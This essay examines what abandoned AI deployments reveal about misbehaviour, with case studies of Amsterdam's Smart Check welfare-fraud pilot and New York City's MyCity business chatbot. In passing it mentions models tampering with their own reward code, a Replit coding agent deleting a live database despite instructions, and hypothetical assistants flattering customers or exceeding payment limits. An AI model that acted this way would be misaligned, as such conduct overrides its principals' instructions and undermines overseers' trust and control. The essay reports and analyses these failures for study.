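# What Abandoned AI Deployments Reveal About Real-World Misbehaviour

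## What counts as an abandoned AI deployment, and what it can be evidence of

An abandoned AI deployment is an AI system that an organisation piloted or put into use and then decided to stop using, wholly or in part. Charities, city governments, employers and software companies have all made such decisions. Between 2014 and 2017, for example, Amazon developed a recruiting tool that scored job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained the tool on a decade of its own hiring. Most of those hired were men, so the tool learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's". Amazon dropped the project when it could not reliably correct the bias.

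Shutdowns like this one interest researchers who study how AI goes wrong. A system in use meets people and situations that its builders did not foresee, and its owner may switch it off because of a fault that no earlier test revealed. But owners also switch systems off because money ran out or hardly anyone used them, and few explain their reasons publicly. How much can an outsider learn about an AI system's behaviour from the fact that its owner abandoned it?

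### Pilots, rollbacks, suspensions and abandonments

A pilot is a limited trial on real cases before a decision on full use. Deployment is full use, in which the system's outputs reach real users or feed into real decisions. In a rollback, the owner replaces a released version with an earlier one. In a suspension, the owner stops using the system for a time and plans to bring it back, or at least leaves that open. Abandonment is the decision to stop using the system.

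It can be hard to tell from outside whether a deployment was abandoned, suspended, rolled back, or just a pilot that ended. Suppose a housing association uses an AI tool to rank repair requests by urgency, and after three months the ranks disappear from its website. The association may have finished a planned three-month pilot, returned to an earlier version that didn't show ranks (a rollback), turned the tool off while the supplier investigated a fault (a suspension), or decided never to use it again (an abandonment). Tenants see the same change in every case. A suspension can also become an abandonment without anyone deciding on one, if nobody ever lifts it.

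Real cases are also hard to classify. After four years, Oregon's human services department halted a "pilot" of a tool for predicting child maltreatment. Amazon's recruiting tool reportedly survived in a reduced form into 2018 (Frimpong, 2026, *AI Debris*). Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it.

Scholars define abandonment differently. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, define it as an organisation's decision to stop building or using an AI system, for any reason, and treat it as neither good nor bad in itself. Their definition includes projects that ended before anyone used them. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, count only decisions that an owner or authority made because of a system's harms or potential harms. This narrower definition suits a study of how campaigns against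 harmful systems succeed, but cases collected under it cannot show how often harm, rather than cost or neglect, leads to abandonment.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a "recall" as getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it, and a "withdrawal" only as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. In ordinary speech, people use "withdrawal" more loosely for rollbacks, suspensions and abandonments.

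### Three ways for a system to fail

Take the chat assistant of an online shop, which answers customers' questions and can pay refunds.

The shop might train its assistant to finish as many conversations as possible without involving staff. The assistant learns to do this by sending people to a help page and closing the chat. This is a specification failure because the assistant does what its builders trained it to do, but its owners wanted it to solve customers' problems.

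Or the assistant might be unreliable, meaning that it attempts the right task but gets it wrong too often or too unpredictably. For example, when asked how long a customer has to return a coat, it might give the right answer nine times and invent a shorter period the tenth time.

Behaviour is misaligned when an AI pursues something its developers or users did not want. For example, an assistant told to pay no more than £50 without approval might pay £400 to a customer who keeps complaining. Or it might tell every customer that their complaint is justified, whatever the facts.

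These categories can overlap. An assistant might flatter customers because the shop trained it on their ratings, and customers rate agreement highly. The ratings would then be the reward signal, the score used in training to make some outputs more likely, and the flattery would be misaligned behaviour caused by a specification failure. Much of the technical literature groups the two together for this reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists a badly chosen goal as one cause of misalignment.

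A system can also competently pursue the wrong goal when its specification is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen when the wrong goal and the right one lead to the same behaviour throughout training. In one experiment that the safety report describes, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Without access to the training data, it can be very hard to tell whether a deployed system had a faulty specification or misgeneralized from a correct one. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) acknowledges that the two are hard to distinguish in specific cases. One kind of failure can also lead to the other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, cites an experiment in which models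 that had learned small tricks such as flattery occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their own reward.

The distinction between unreliable and misaligned behaviour is just as unclear. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code runner. One of its examples of unreliability is a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The same incident could equally be described as the assistant exceeding its authority, which would make it a case of misalignment.

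Repetition helps to separate the two. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is error that changes between attempts. The researchers associate high bias, where a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, with pursuit of a wrong goal. Failures from high variance look more like industrial accidents. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or acted.

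This split has a limit, because a consistent error need not come from a strange goal. If the shop's staff forgot to update the returns policy in the assistant's files, the assistant will be wrong 30 times out of 30. Consistent agents aren't necessarily good ones either. On the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, an agent that always fails gets the top score of 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A more practical problem with withdrawn systems is that the public usually sees only one or a few notorious outputs, and nobody can run the system another 30 times once it is gone.

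### From the withdrawal back to the behaviour

Concluding that a system misbehaved because its owner withdrew it assumes that the system behaved in an unwanted way, someone noticed, someone found the cause, and the owner withdrew the system in response. Any of these steps can be missing, and owners both drop systems that worked well and keep systems that didn't.

Some AI deployments are abandoned without any misbehaviour. NIST's *Manage*, guidance on AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists "end of its lifetime" first among the occasions for shutting a system down. One practitioner in Chappidi and Singh's survey reported that a chatbot for public assistance applications was abandoned at the deployment stage, and thought the organisation might return to it given "better employee bandwidth", which is a matter of staffing. In other cases, people object to a system's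 purpose. Tenants of a Brooklyn apartment complex fought their landlord's plan for facial recognition before it was in use, and Johnson and colleagues point out that a more accurate surveillance tool may still violate civil rights.

Even where the behaviour did occur, it may have gone unnoticed. Automated monitors miss a good deal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure excludes incidents that neither caught. Rare failures are the hardest to catch in a short trial. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, so a pilot can end well and the owner can move to full use before a catastrophic failure occurs. Outsiders also cannot report on a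 system they have never heard of. The city of Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before the public knew of it. Even when someone does report a problem, the owner can refuse to believe them. When a user described harmful advice from Tessa, the chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association, the association's vice president of communications accused her of lying, and later retracted the accusation.

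Finding the cause requires records of what users typed, which actions the system took, and who changed its settings and when. NIST asks organisations to preserve such material and to carry out a root-cause analysis whenever they deactivate a system. Few outsiders see the result. Frimpong notes that nobody independent audited Amazon's recruiting tool and that the company published no account of what happened and why. Jordan's government will not disclose which poverty indicators its cash-assistance algorithm uses, so critics could not trace the system's decisions to a cause. That system was still in use when Johnson and colleagues wrote. An owner may also withdraw a system without learning what was wrong with it. Inferring misbehaviour from the withdrawal then happens to be correct, but it does not show which of the three kinds of failure occurred.

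The owner's motive for ending a deployment can also be unclear. Critics attacked Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, over the risk of misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. Both reasons may have counted, and the public statement isn't enough to tell. Oregon stopped its child maltreatment pilot two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it, which suggests that publicity decided the timing, regardless of how the tool had behaved over the previous four years.

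Faulty systems are not always abandoned. An owner may know about a fault and carry on, or may repair the system. Another practitioner in Chappidi and Singh's survey warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client's priority was to have an AI product. Independent investigators found flaws in a sepsis prediction model that the health software company Epic supplied to several hundred US hospitals. Epic then rebuilt the model with different inputs and a different target, so a list of abandoned systems would leave out that failure.

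An invented example shows how these breaks weaken the inference from withdrawal to misbehaviour. Imagine 100 deployed systems, of which 20 misbehave. People notice the misbehaviour in 10 cases and find the cause in 5, and owners withdraw 3 systems in response. Owners also drop 20 of the 100 for unrelated reasons, and 4 of those happen to be misbehaving too. Of the 23 withdrawn systems, 7 had misbehaved, or about 30%, compared with 20% of all systems, so a withdrawal alone is only weak evidence of misbehaviour. Another 13 misbehaving systems are still running. With a post-mortem for each withdrawal, an investigator could identify the 3 systems withdrawn for misbehaviour, and perhaps the other 4 that misbehaved.

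### What withdrawals might add

Besides withdrawals, evidence about misbehaviour can come from pre-deployment evaluations, monitoring and incident reports. Pre-deployment evaluations are tests that developers or outside experts run on a system before it is released or used internally. Monitoring collects logs, alerts and complaints while the system runs. Incident reports describe events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Some definitions also include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

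The strong claim for withdrawals, that they show failures these other sources miss, has some merit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, and some problems may appear only in use. For example, a tool might pass its tests and then give poor advice during a pilot, with alert staff correcting it every time. Because nobody is harmed, the case falls outside the harm-based definitions that Sidhu and colleagues find in the EU's AI Act and in the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. If the monitoring logs are also kept private, the end of the pilot may be the only sign of trouble that outsiders see. If nobody follows it up, the result is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted or were reported.

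But if an owner withdrew a system because it misbehaved, a monitor, a complaint or an audit had already detected the misbehaviour. The withdrawal can give the owner a reason to record the facts and share them, though many owners do neither. The weak form of the claim allows for this, because it holds only that withdrawals are one more useful source for finding cases that deserve a closer look.

A sceptic could object that most endings are better evidence of budget and management problems than of AI behaviour. The practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed did mostly cite development difficulties, scarce resources and organisational factors. The best-known withdrawals also tend to be ones that journalists or campaigners had already investigated, so studying them may reveal little that newspapers had not reported.

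The sceptic's categories of money and behaviour overlap, because an unreliable assistant is expensive when somebody has to check its answers. In a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI, and the burden of checking was part of that concern. A manager who cancels the online shop's assistant as too costly may be doing so because it got one in ten questions about coats wrong, or because the budget was smaller that year.

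## Amsterdam's welfare fraud pilot

In 2023 the city of Amsterdam piloted Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), an algorithm that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city stopped the pilot that November because it could not rule out discrimination. Outsiders can check that reason against the results because the city disclosed several versions of the model and helped reporters test them. Such scrutiny is rare even for systems that stay in use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations of deployed public-sector AI exist.

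In January 2023, before the pilot began, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a public records request, and Amsterdam handed over code and documents straight away. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, officials were confident at the time that they had built a fair system. Privacy law barred them from sharing data on individual applicants, so the reporters wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real records, and the reporters received totals for each demographic group. This arrangement depends on the city's honesty. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of altered numbers, but the city could not reproduce its own division of the data into training and test sets. Lighthouse published its analysis in June 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

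### Rotterdam's earlier system

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over an algorithm for spotting fraud in childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Rotterdam had its own scandal over a machine learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, that it used from 2017 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained the model and counted 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI deel 2* recounts that Rotterdam's municipal auditors had already criticised the tool in 2021, giving spoken language as an example of a trait that can point indirectly to a person's origin.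 The city's defence, in parliamentary answers published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, was that an internal audit had found that avoiding bias had been carefully considered, and that the model did not use nationality as an input. Yet Rotterdam later told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

It is unclear what ended Rotterdam's system. *Rotterdam Risk Score*, a web page about the model, says the city used it from 2017 to 2021. But the *MIT Technology Review* story, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), says the 2023 investigation eventually forced the city to suspend it. If the 2021 end date is right, the system was no longer running when the journalists exposed it.

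Amsterdam's officials hoped Smart Check would let them investigate fewer applicants, find errors in a larger share of those investigated, and treat vulnerable groups more fairly than caseworkers did. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

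### How Smart Check scored an application

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to the investigations department if it looks suspicious. Investigators can request bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city intended Smart Check to replace the caseworker's initial review.

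The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, including earlier applications or benefits, income, total assets, housing situation and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that works much like a points table. Training produces a separate curve for each input, and the curve converts an applicant's value on that input into points, which may be negative. The "boosting" refers to how training builds the curves, in many small steps that each correct some of the remaining error. To score an applicant, the model adds up the points and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. In its simplest form:

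score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅)))

Here *x*₁ to *x*₁₅ are the applicant's details, *f*₁ to *f*₁₅ are the curves, and *b* is a starting value that is the same for everyone. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

An invented applicant starts at −0.5. Two earlier applications add 0.4, four addresses add 0.6, some savings subtract 0.2, and the other twelve inputs add nothing. The total is 0.3, which gives a score of 0.57, so the model flags her. Three addresses would add only 0.4, giving a total of 0.1 and a score of 0.52, and she would not be flagged. The model is explainable because a caseworker can see that the fourth address put her over the threshold, but this doesn't establish whether a fourth address is a good reason to investigate anyone.

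After the system flagged an application, one member of the enforcement staff checked whether it deserved investigation, a colleague investigated it, and an employee of another department decided whether to reject it.

### What "worth investigating" meant

The curves came from 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients, each labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating. Training adjusted the points until the scores matched the labels as closely as possible. The model was therefore trained to predict what the city's staff had counted as worth investigating.

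That category was broad. An investigation can end in a rejection, a lower benefit or just a request to correct the paperwork, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, although according to Bodaar's figures more than half of investigations find no wrongdoing. The two figures may cover different sets of cases, but they would also be consistent with a label that included many cases without wrongdoing.

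The city could have chosen a different label. If the aim was to keep people out of debt, it could have marked cases where an applicant stood to be overpaid by so much that repaying the money would cause hardship. If the aim was to catch fraud, it could have marked only deliberate deception. The Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, put fraud at around 3% of applications, so this label would have left far fewer positive cases. Each choice would have produced a different points table from the same files, which is why the label is part of the specification. A model that predicted the city's label perfectly could still have led the city to investigate people whose mistakes would never have put them in debt.

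Another weakness of labels from past investigations is that they exist only for people someone chose to investigate. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of the beneficiary population, and nobody knows what investigating the rest would have found. Sennay Ghebreab, director of the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, whom the city consulted, warned that historical data would carry historical biases. If caseworkers had more often been wrong about one ethnic group, the model could learn to predict more errors for that group.

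### The first bias test and the reweighting

Before the pilot, the city ran its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

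The city had also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers erred in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

"Wrongly flagged more often" can mean several things. Lighthouse worked out four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged applicants, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
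| Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last because a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that needless investigations do harm and that all groups should bear an equal share of that harm.

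Equality on one measure can rule out equality on another, because they are linked:

share of group wrongly flagged = share of group flagged × share of flags that are wrong

If the left-hand side is the same for two groups and the model flags one group more often, a smaller share of its flags on that group must be wrong.

To bring the groups closer together, the city reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. In an invented example with weights that go in the same directions as Amsterdam's, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants were worth investigating. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 gives both groups 50 cases worth investigating. If each remaining Western case then counts as 0.83 and each remaining non-Western case as 1.25, the weighted data contain no overall link between nationality and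 the label.

Nationality was not one of the model's inputs, though, so reweighting the training data could only change the points for inputs that tend to go with nationality. Those points apply to everybody, so correcting for one group can shift the errors onto another. After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis.

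Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its algorithms, wrote to officials with a related worry, that a model could look fair to migrants as a whole but still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. But the reweighted model had passed the test the city set, and in internal testing it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

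### What happened on live applications

The pilot ran for some months between April and August 2023, though accounts of the exact dates differ. The city ran the model on nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it flagged more applicants than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias also returned in the opposite direction:

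| Who was checking | Wrong flags fell more often on |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, on 2021–22 applications | non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | men; nationalities about equal |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

In the pilot the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men.

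The model probably flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, while far fewer of the new applications were. Its scores therefore came out too high, and too many passed the 0.56 threshold. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

One possibility is that the new applicants differed from the people in the old files. In an example with invented numbers, a model flags anyone with more than three addresses. The old files cover 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch people, and in each group 8 people have more than three addresses but correct applications. The model wrongly flags 8% of both groups, so it passes its fairness test. Then 400 Dutch and 400 non-Dutch people apply. Many of the Dutch applicants are young and have moved between shared flats. Caseworkers rarely sent such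 people for investigation, so the old files contained few of them. The same model now wrongly flags 60 of the Dutch applicants (15%) and 32 of the non-Dutch applicants (8%).

Chance may also have played a part. The articles about the pilot compare rates between groups without giving the number of flags behind them, though Lighthouse Reports also released a dataset that breaks down the pilot's right and wrong flags by group. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of the pilot's applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 61 of the 800 women and 50 of the 800 men. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.85 to 1.75, so these results would be compatible with a model that wrongly flags women 15% less often than men, or 75% more often. At these rates, the city would have needed around 5,300 applications to distinguish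 a gap of this size from chance. Estimates for smaller groups are even less certain. If the model flagged ten single fathers and four of the flags were wrong, the error rate would be 40%, with an interval from about 12% to 74%.

This may be why the city's side described the bias result more cautiously than the reporters did. In *Slimme Check*, an account published on the city's research platform, Goelzer (2024) calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. Both statements are consistent with a measured gap that might be due to chance.

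The accounts of the model's accuracy conflict more sharply. Openresearch.amsterdam, the platform that carries Goelzer's account, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags. Lighthouse found that the model led to more investigations with almost no gain in accuracy. Lighthouse also reports that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. But according to the *MIT Technology Review* story, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse's version deserves more weight because it published its data and code, while the platform's account gives no figures.

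Smart Check had problems of both specification and reliability. The choice of label would have been questionable even if the model had predicted it perfectly. The city had also specified and tested for fairness, but the result did not hold up on new applicants. The pilot therefore revealed a fault that earlier tests had missed, as one would expect if the strong claim for studying withdrawals is right. But the city found the fault by monitoring the pilot, so it would have known about it even if it had continued.

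### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. His formal reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. At a later meeting he said he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. His decision therefore rested on both the model's behaviour and the political criticism it would have caused. In April 2024 the council agreed to end development altogether.

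No pilot of this size could have provided certainty about bias. That autumn, Amsterdam's municipal auditors had urged the city's executive to discuss with the council how much certainty to demand. The executive accepted the advice in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), dated 10 October, and promised proposals for the first half of 2024, but Groot Wassink stopped the pilot before then.

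De Koning and others on the team did not think the results justified scrapping Smart Check. He wanted about twelve more months to test and refine it. On the invented figures above, that would have been enough time, at the pilot's pace, to collect the applications needed to tell a 22% gap from chance. But more applicants would have faced needless investigations in the meantime.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. "It's a bit like no decision", he said. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. This is a strong argument against treating the shutdown as a return to safety, but a weaker one for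 continuing, since the pilot had not shown Smart Check to be any fairer than the caseworkers.

The city planned to investigate bias among its staff. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the council, proposed adding random checks to those that staff start because something looks suspicious. Random checks would also produce results for people nobody suspected, which Smart Check's training data lacked. A promised report on human bias in the welfare process had been postponed several times and was still not out when the reporters published in June 2025.

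Bodaar, who had supported the project, no longer wanted to use AI to assess welfare applicants. "Niente, zero, nada", he said. He thought it had perhaps been a mistake to start with one of the most complicated systems.

### The people who opposed it from the start

The Participation Council first heard about Smart Check in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022, before the first bias test, it advised the city to stop. It objected that the model treated age as a sign of risk, and that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate. The developers removed age and some other inputs in response, but the council's main demand was to end the experiment. "We distrusted it from the start", said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. The possibility of discrimination was one of her reasons, and she said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory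 too.

De Koning doubted that the full council would ever have approved, because "there was too much emotion in that group". But the council's concern about discrimination became the alderman's reason for stopping. Other objections did not depend on the pilot's results. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" when a decision was wrong. De Zwart questioned whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, asked what else the money could have paid for. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

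Welfare recipients elsewhere share some of this distrust. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports on surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a slow decision by a human and a faster one by an AI that wrongly rejected more applicants. Welfare recipients turned down the AI more often than non-recipients did. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

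### What the public register says

The Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness* because of automatic translation, gives the status as "Out of use" and the end date as September 2023. It includes no results and no reason why the pilot ended. The entry still describes the pilot in the present tense and lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics" and judges better than staff which applications to investigate. The city wrote this text before the pilot, and it was still there after the entry's last update in September 2025.

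Sources disagree even on the date. September 2023 is two months before Groot Wassink announced his decision and seven months before the council agreed to it. Lighthouse puts the final shelving in autumn 2024, while the Max Planck Society says the city suspended the programme in 2025.

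## New York City's business chatbot

Amsterdam ended its pilot within months over faults its own staff had measured, but New York City kept a chatbot online for 22 months after reporters showed that it was advising businesses to break the law. The bot answered business owners' questions about city rules and was part of MyCity, a website meant to bring the city's services together. It went live in September 2023, and the city took it down in early February 2026, about a month after a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office.

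At an event in October 2023, New York City promised that its chatbot's answers would be drawn from more than 2,000 of the city's business web pages (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, transcript). The city launched the bot as a pilot, Allen reported for Reuters in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*. Two years later it was still labeled "beta", and officials had no plans to change that, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The bot was nevertheless a deployment in practice, because anyone could use it and no decision about full use was pending.

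### What the reporters found

The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026) is a republished investigation that first appeared on 29 March 2024. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that covers technology, compared the bot's answers with the actual rules. Three of the wrong answers were these:

| Question | The bot's answer | The actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes, no city regulation requires businesses to accept it | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept cash |
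| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, with an exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |

The city council passed the cash law to protect customers without bank accounts, so an owner who refused cash on the bot's advice would have broken the law and turned those customers away. Nobody knows whether any owner did. The city said it would review questions to improve the bot but otherwise delete the data within 30 days.

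The bot's answers also varied. One reporter got the correct answer about vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one. If the bot had been equally likely to answer right or wrong each time, ten wrong answers in a row would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The error on this question was therefore mostly what Hägele and colleagues call bias, at least at that time. But the bot was unreliable rather than misaligned, like the shop assistant with the out-of-date returns policy.

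### Where the errors come from

The city published little about the bot's design, except that it ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and used city web pages. Chatbots of this type usually combine a language model with a search step called retrieval. Beforehand, software cuts the documents into short passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks something, the software converts the question in the same way and looks for the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness is

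similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

where *q* is the list for the question and *d* the list for a passage. A value of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The software hands the best few passages to the model along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

The search can miss the relevant rule. Suppose the software gives the model only the three highest-scoring passages, and a restaurant owner asks whether she can go cash-free. Passages on card fees, payment apps and sales tax score 0.84, 0.81 and 0.78, while the passage on the cash law, which uses the words "paper currency", scores 0.76, so the model never receives it. The model may then write that no rule bans going cash-free, even though three passages that don't mention a ban are poor evidence for that.

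The rule may also be missing from the documents, or the page may be out of date. In spring 2024 Entrepreneur, a business magazine, asked the bot whether businesses must post the full price of an item, including any credit card surcharge. It answered no, although a law that took effect that February required them to. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025) describes a similar fault in Atlanta's city chatbot, which gave a user who asked how to get a business licence a link to general information instead of the updated procedure.

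Even when given the right passage, a model can override it or fill gaps from its training. Zhou Yu, a computer scientist at Columbia University, explained in Brick Underground's *We asked NYC's chatbot our real estate questions* that a model might "hallucinate extra information". The property site may have seen this when it asked about heating. The bot correctly gave the daytime minimum as 68°F, but said the night-time minimum was 55°F and applied only in cold weather. It is actually 62°F, whatever the weather. An outdated city page could have caused the same mistake.

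Sometimes a chatbot gives wrong advice because it accepts a false assumption in the question. An owner who asks how much of her waiters' tips she may keep assumes that she may keep some. The search returns pages about tips, and the model may suggest a percentage instead of correcting her. Lawyers who reviewed chatbots' advice for *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) listed accepting the user's framing among the bots' main failures.

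To find out which fault caused a particular answer, an investigator would need to see the passages the search returned, but New York's bot often gave no links.

### What the city changed, and what later tests found

Within four days of the investigation, the city added a warning not to use the bot's responses as legal or professional advice. For The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), reporters asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it answered yes. A tenant lawyer had earlier asked it whether tenants can withhold rent if a landlord doesn't make repairs, and received a plain "no". The reporters asked the same question twice and got very different answers both times, so the city may already have been altering the bot.

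Other newsrooms got mixed results that spring. Quartz asked about rental assistance and got the correct answer. Offenhartz (2024) tested the bot for the Associated Press on 3 April and reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that it was misstating local policies. By 11 April the bot had become more cautious, and when Brick Underground asked whether landlords had to accept vouchers or rental assistance, it replied that it didn't know.

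In March 2025 the city added material from 311, its general information service, to the chatbot. The city's technology office and the comptroller, who audits city agencies, both examined the bot later that year.

| When | Who tested | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | The Markup | 1, asked by ten people | Wrong all ten times |
| Spring 2024 | Quartz | 1 | Right |
| 2 April 2024 | The Markup | 2, one of them asked twice | Wrong on professional advice; changed answers on withholding rent |
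| Spring 2024 | Entrepreneur | 1 reported | Wrong |
| April 2024 | Brick Underground | 13 from renters | No answer to any |
| April 2024 | Brick Underground | 10 on landlords' duties | 2 right, 1 partly wrong |
| Summer 2025 | Technology office | 48 that the bot should have answered | No answer to 23 |
| 2025 | New York City Comptroller | 1 on restaurant rubbish, asked twice | No answer, then a detailed one |

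These tests are too small and too different from each other to show a trend in accuracy, but the type of failure did change. In March 2024 the bot gave confident false answers. Later it more often gave no answer, even to questions about childcare applications or the name of the current mayor. This is less dangerous than inventing rules, but it gives a business owner little help. Small changes in wording also affected the replies. The auditors got nothing useful when they asked about a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old", but got a detailed reply when they wrote "5 year old kid".

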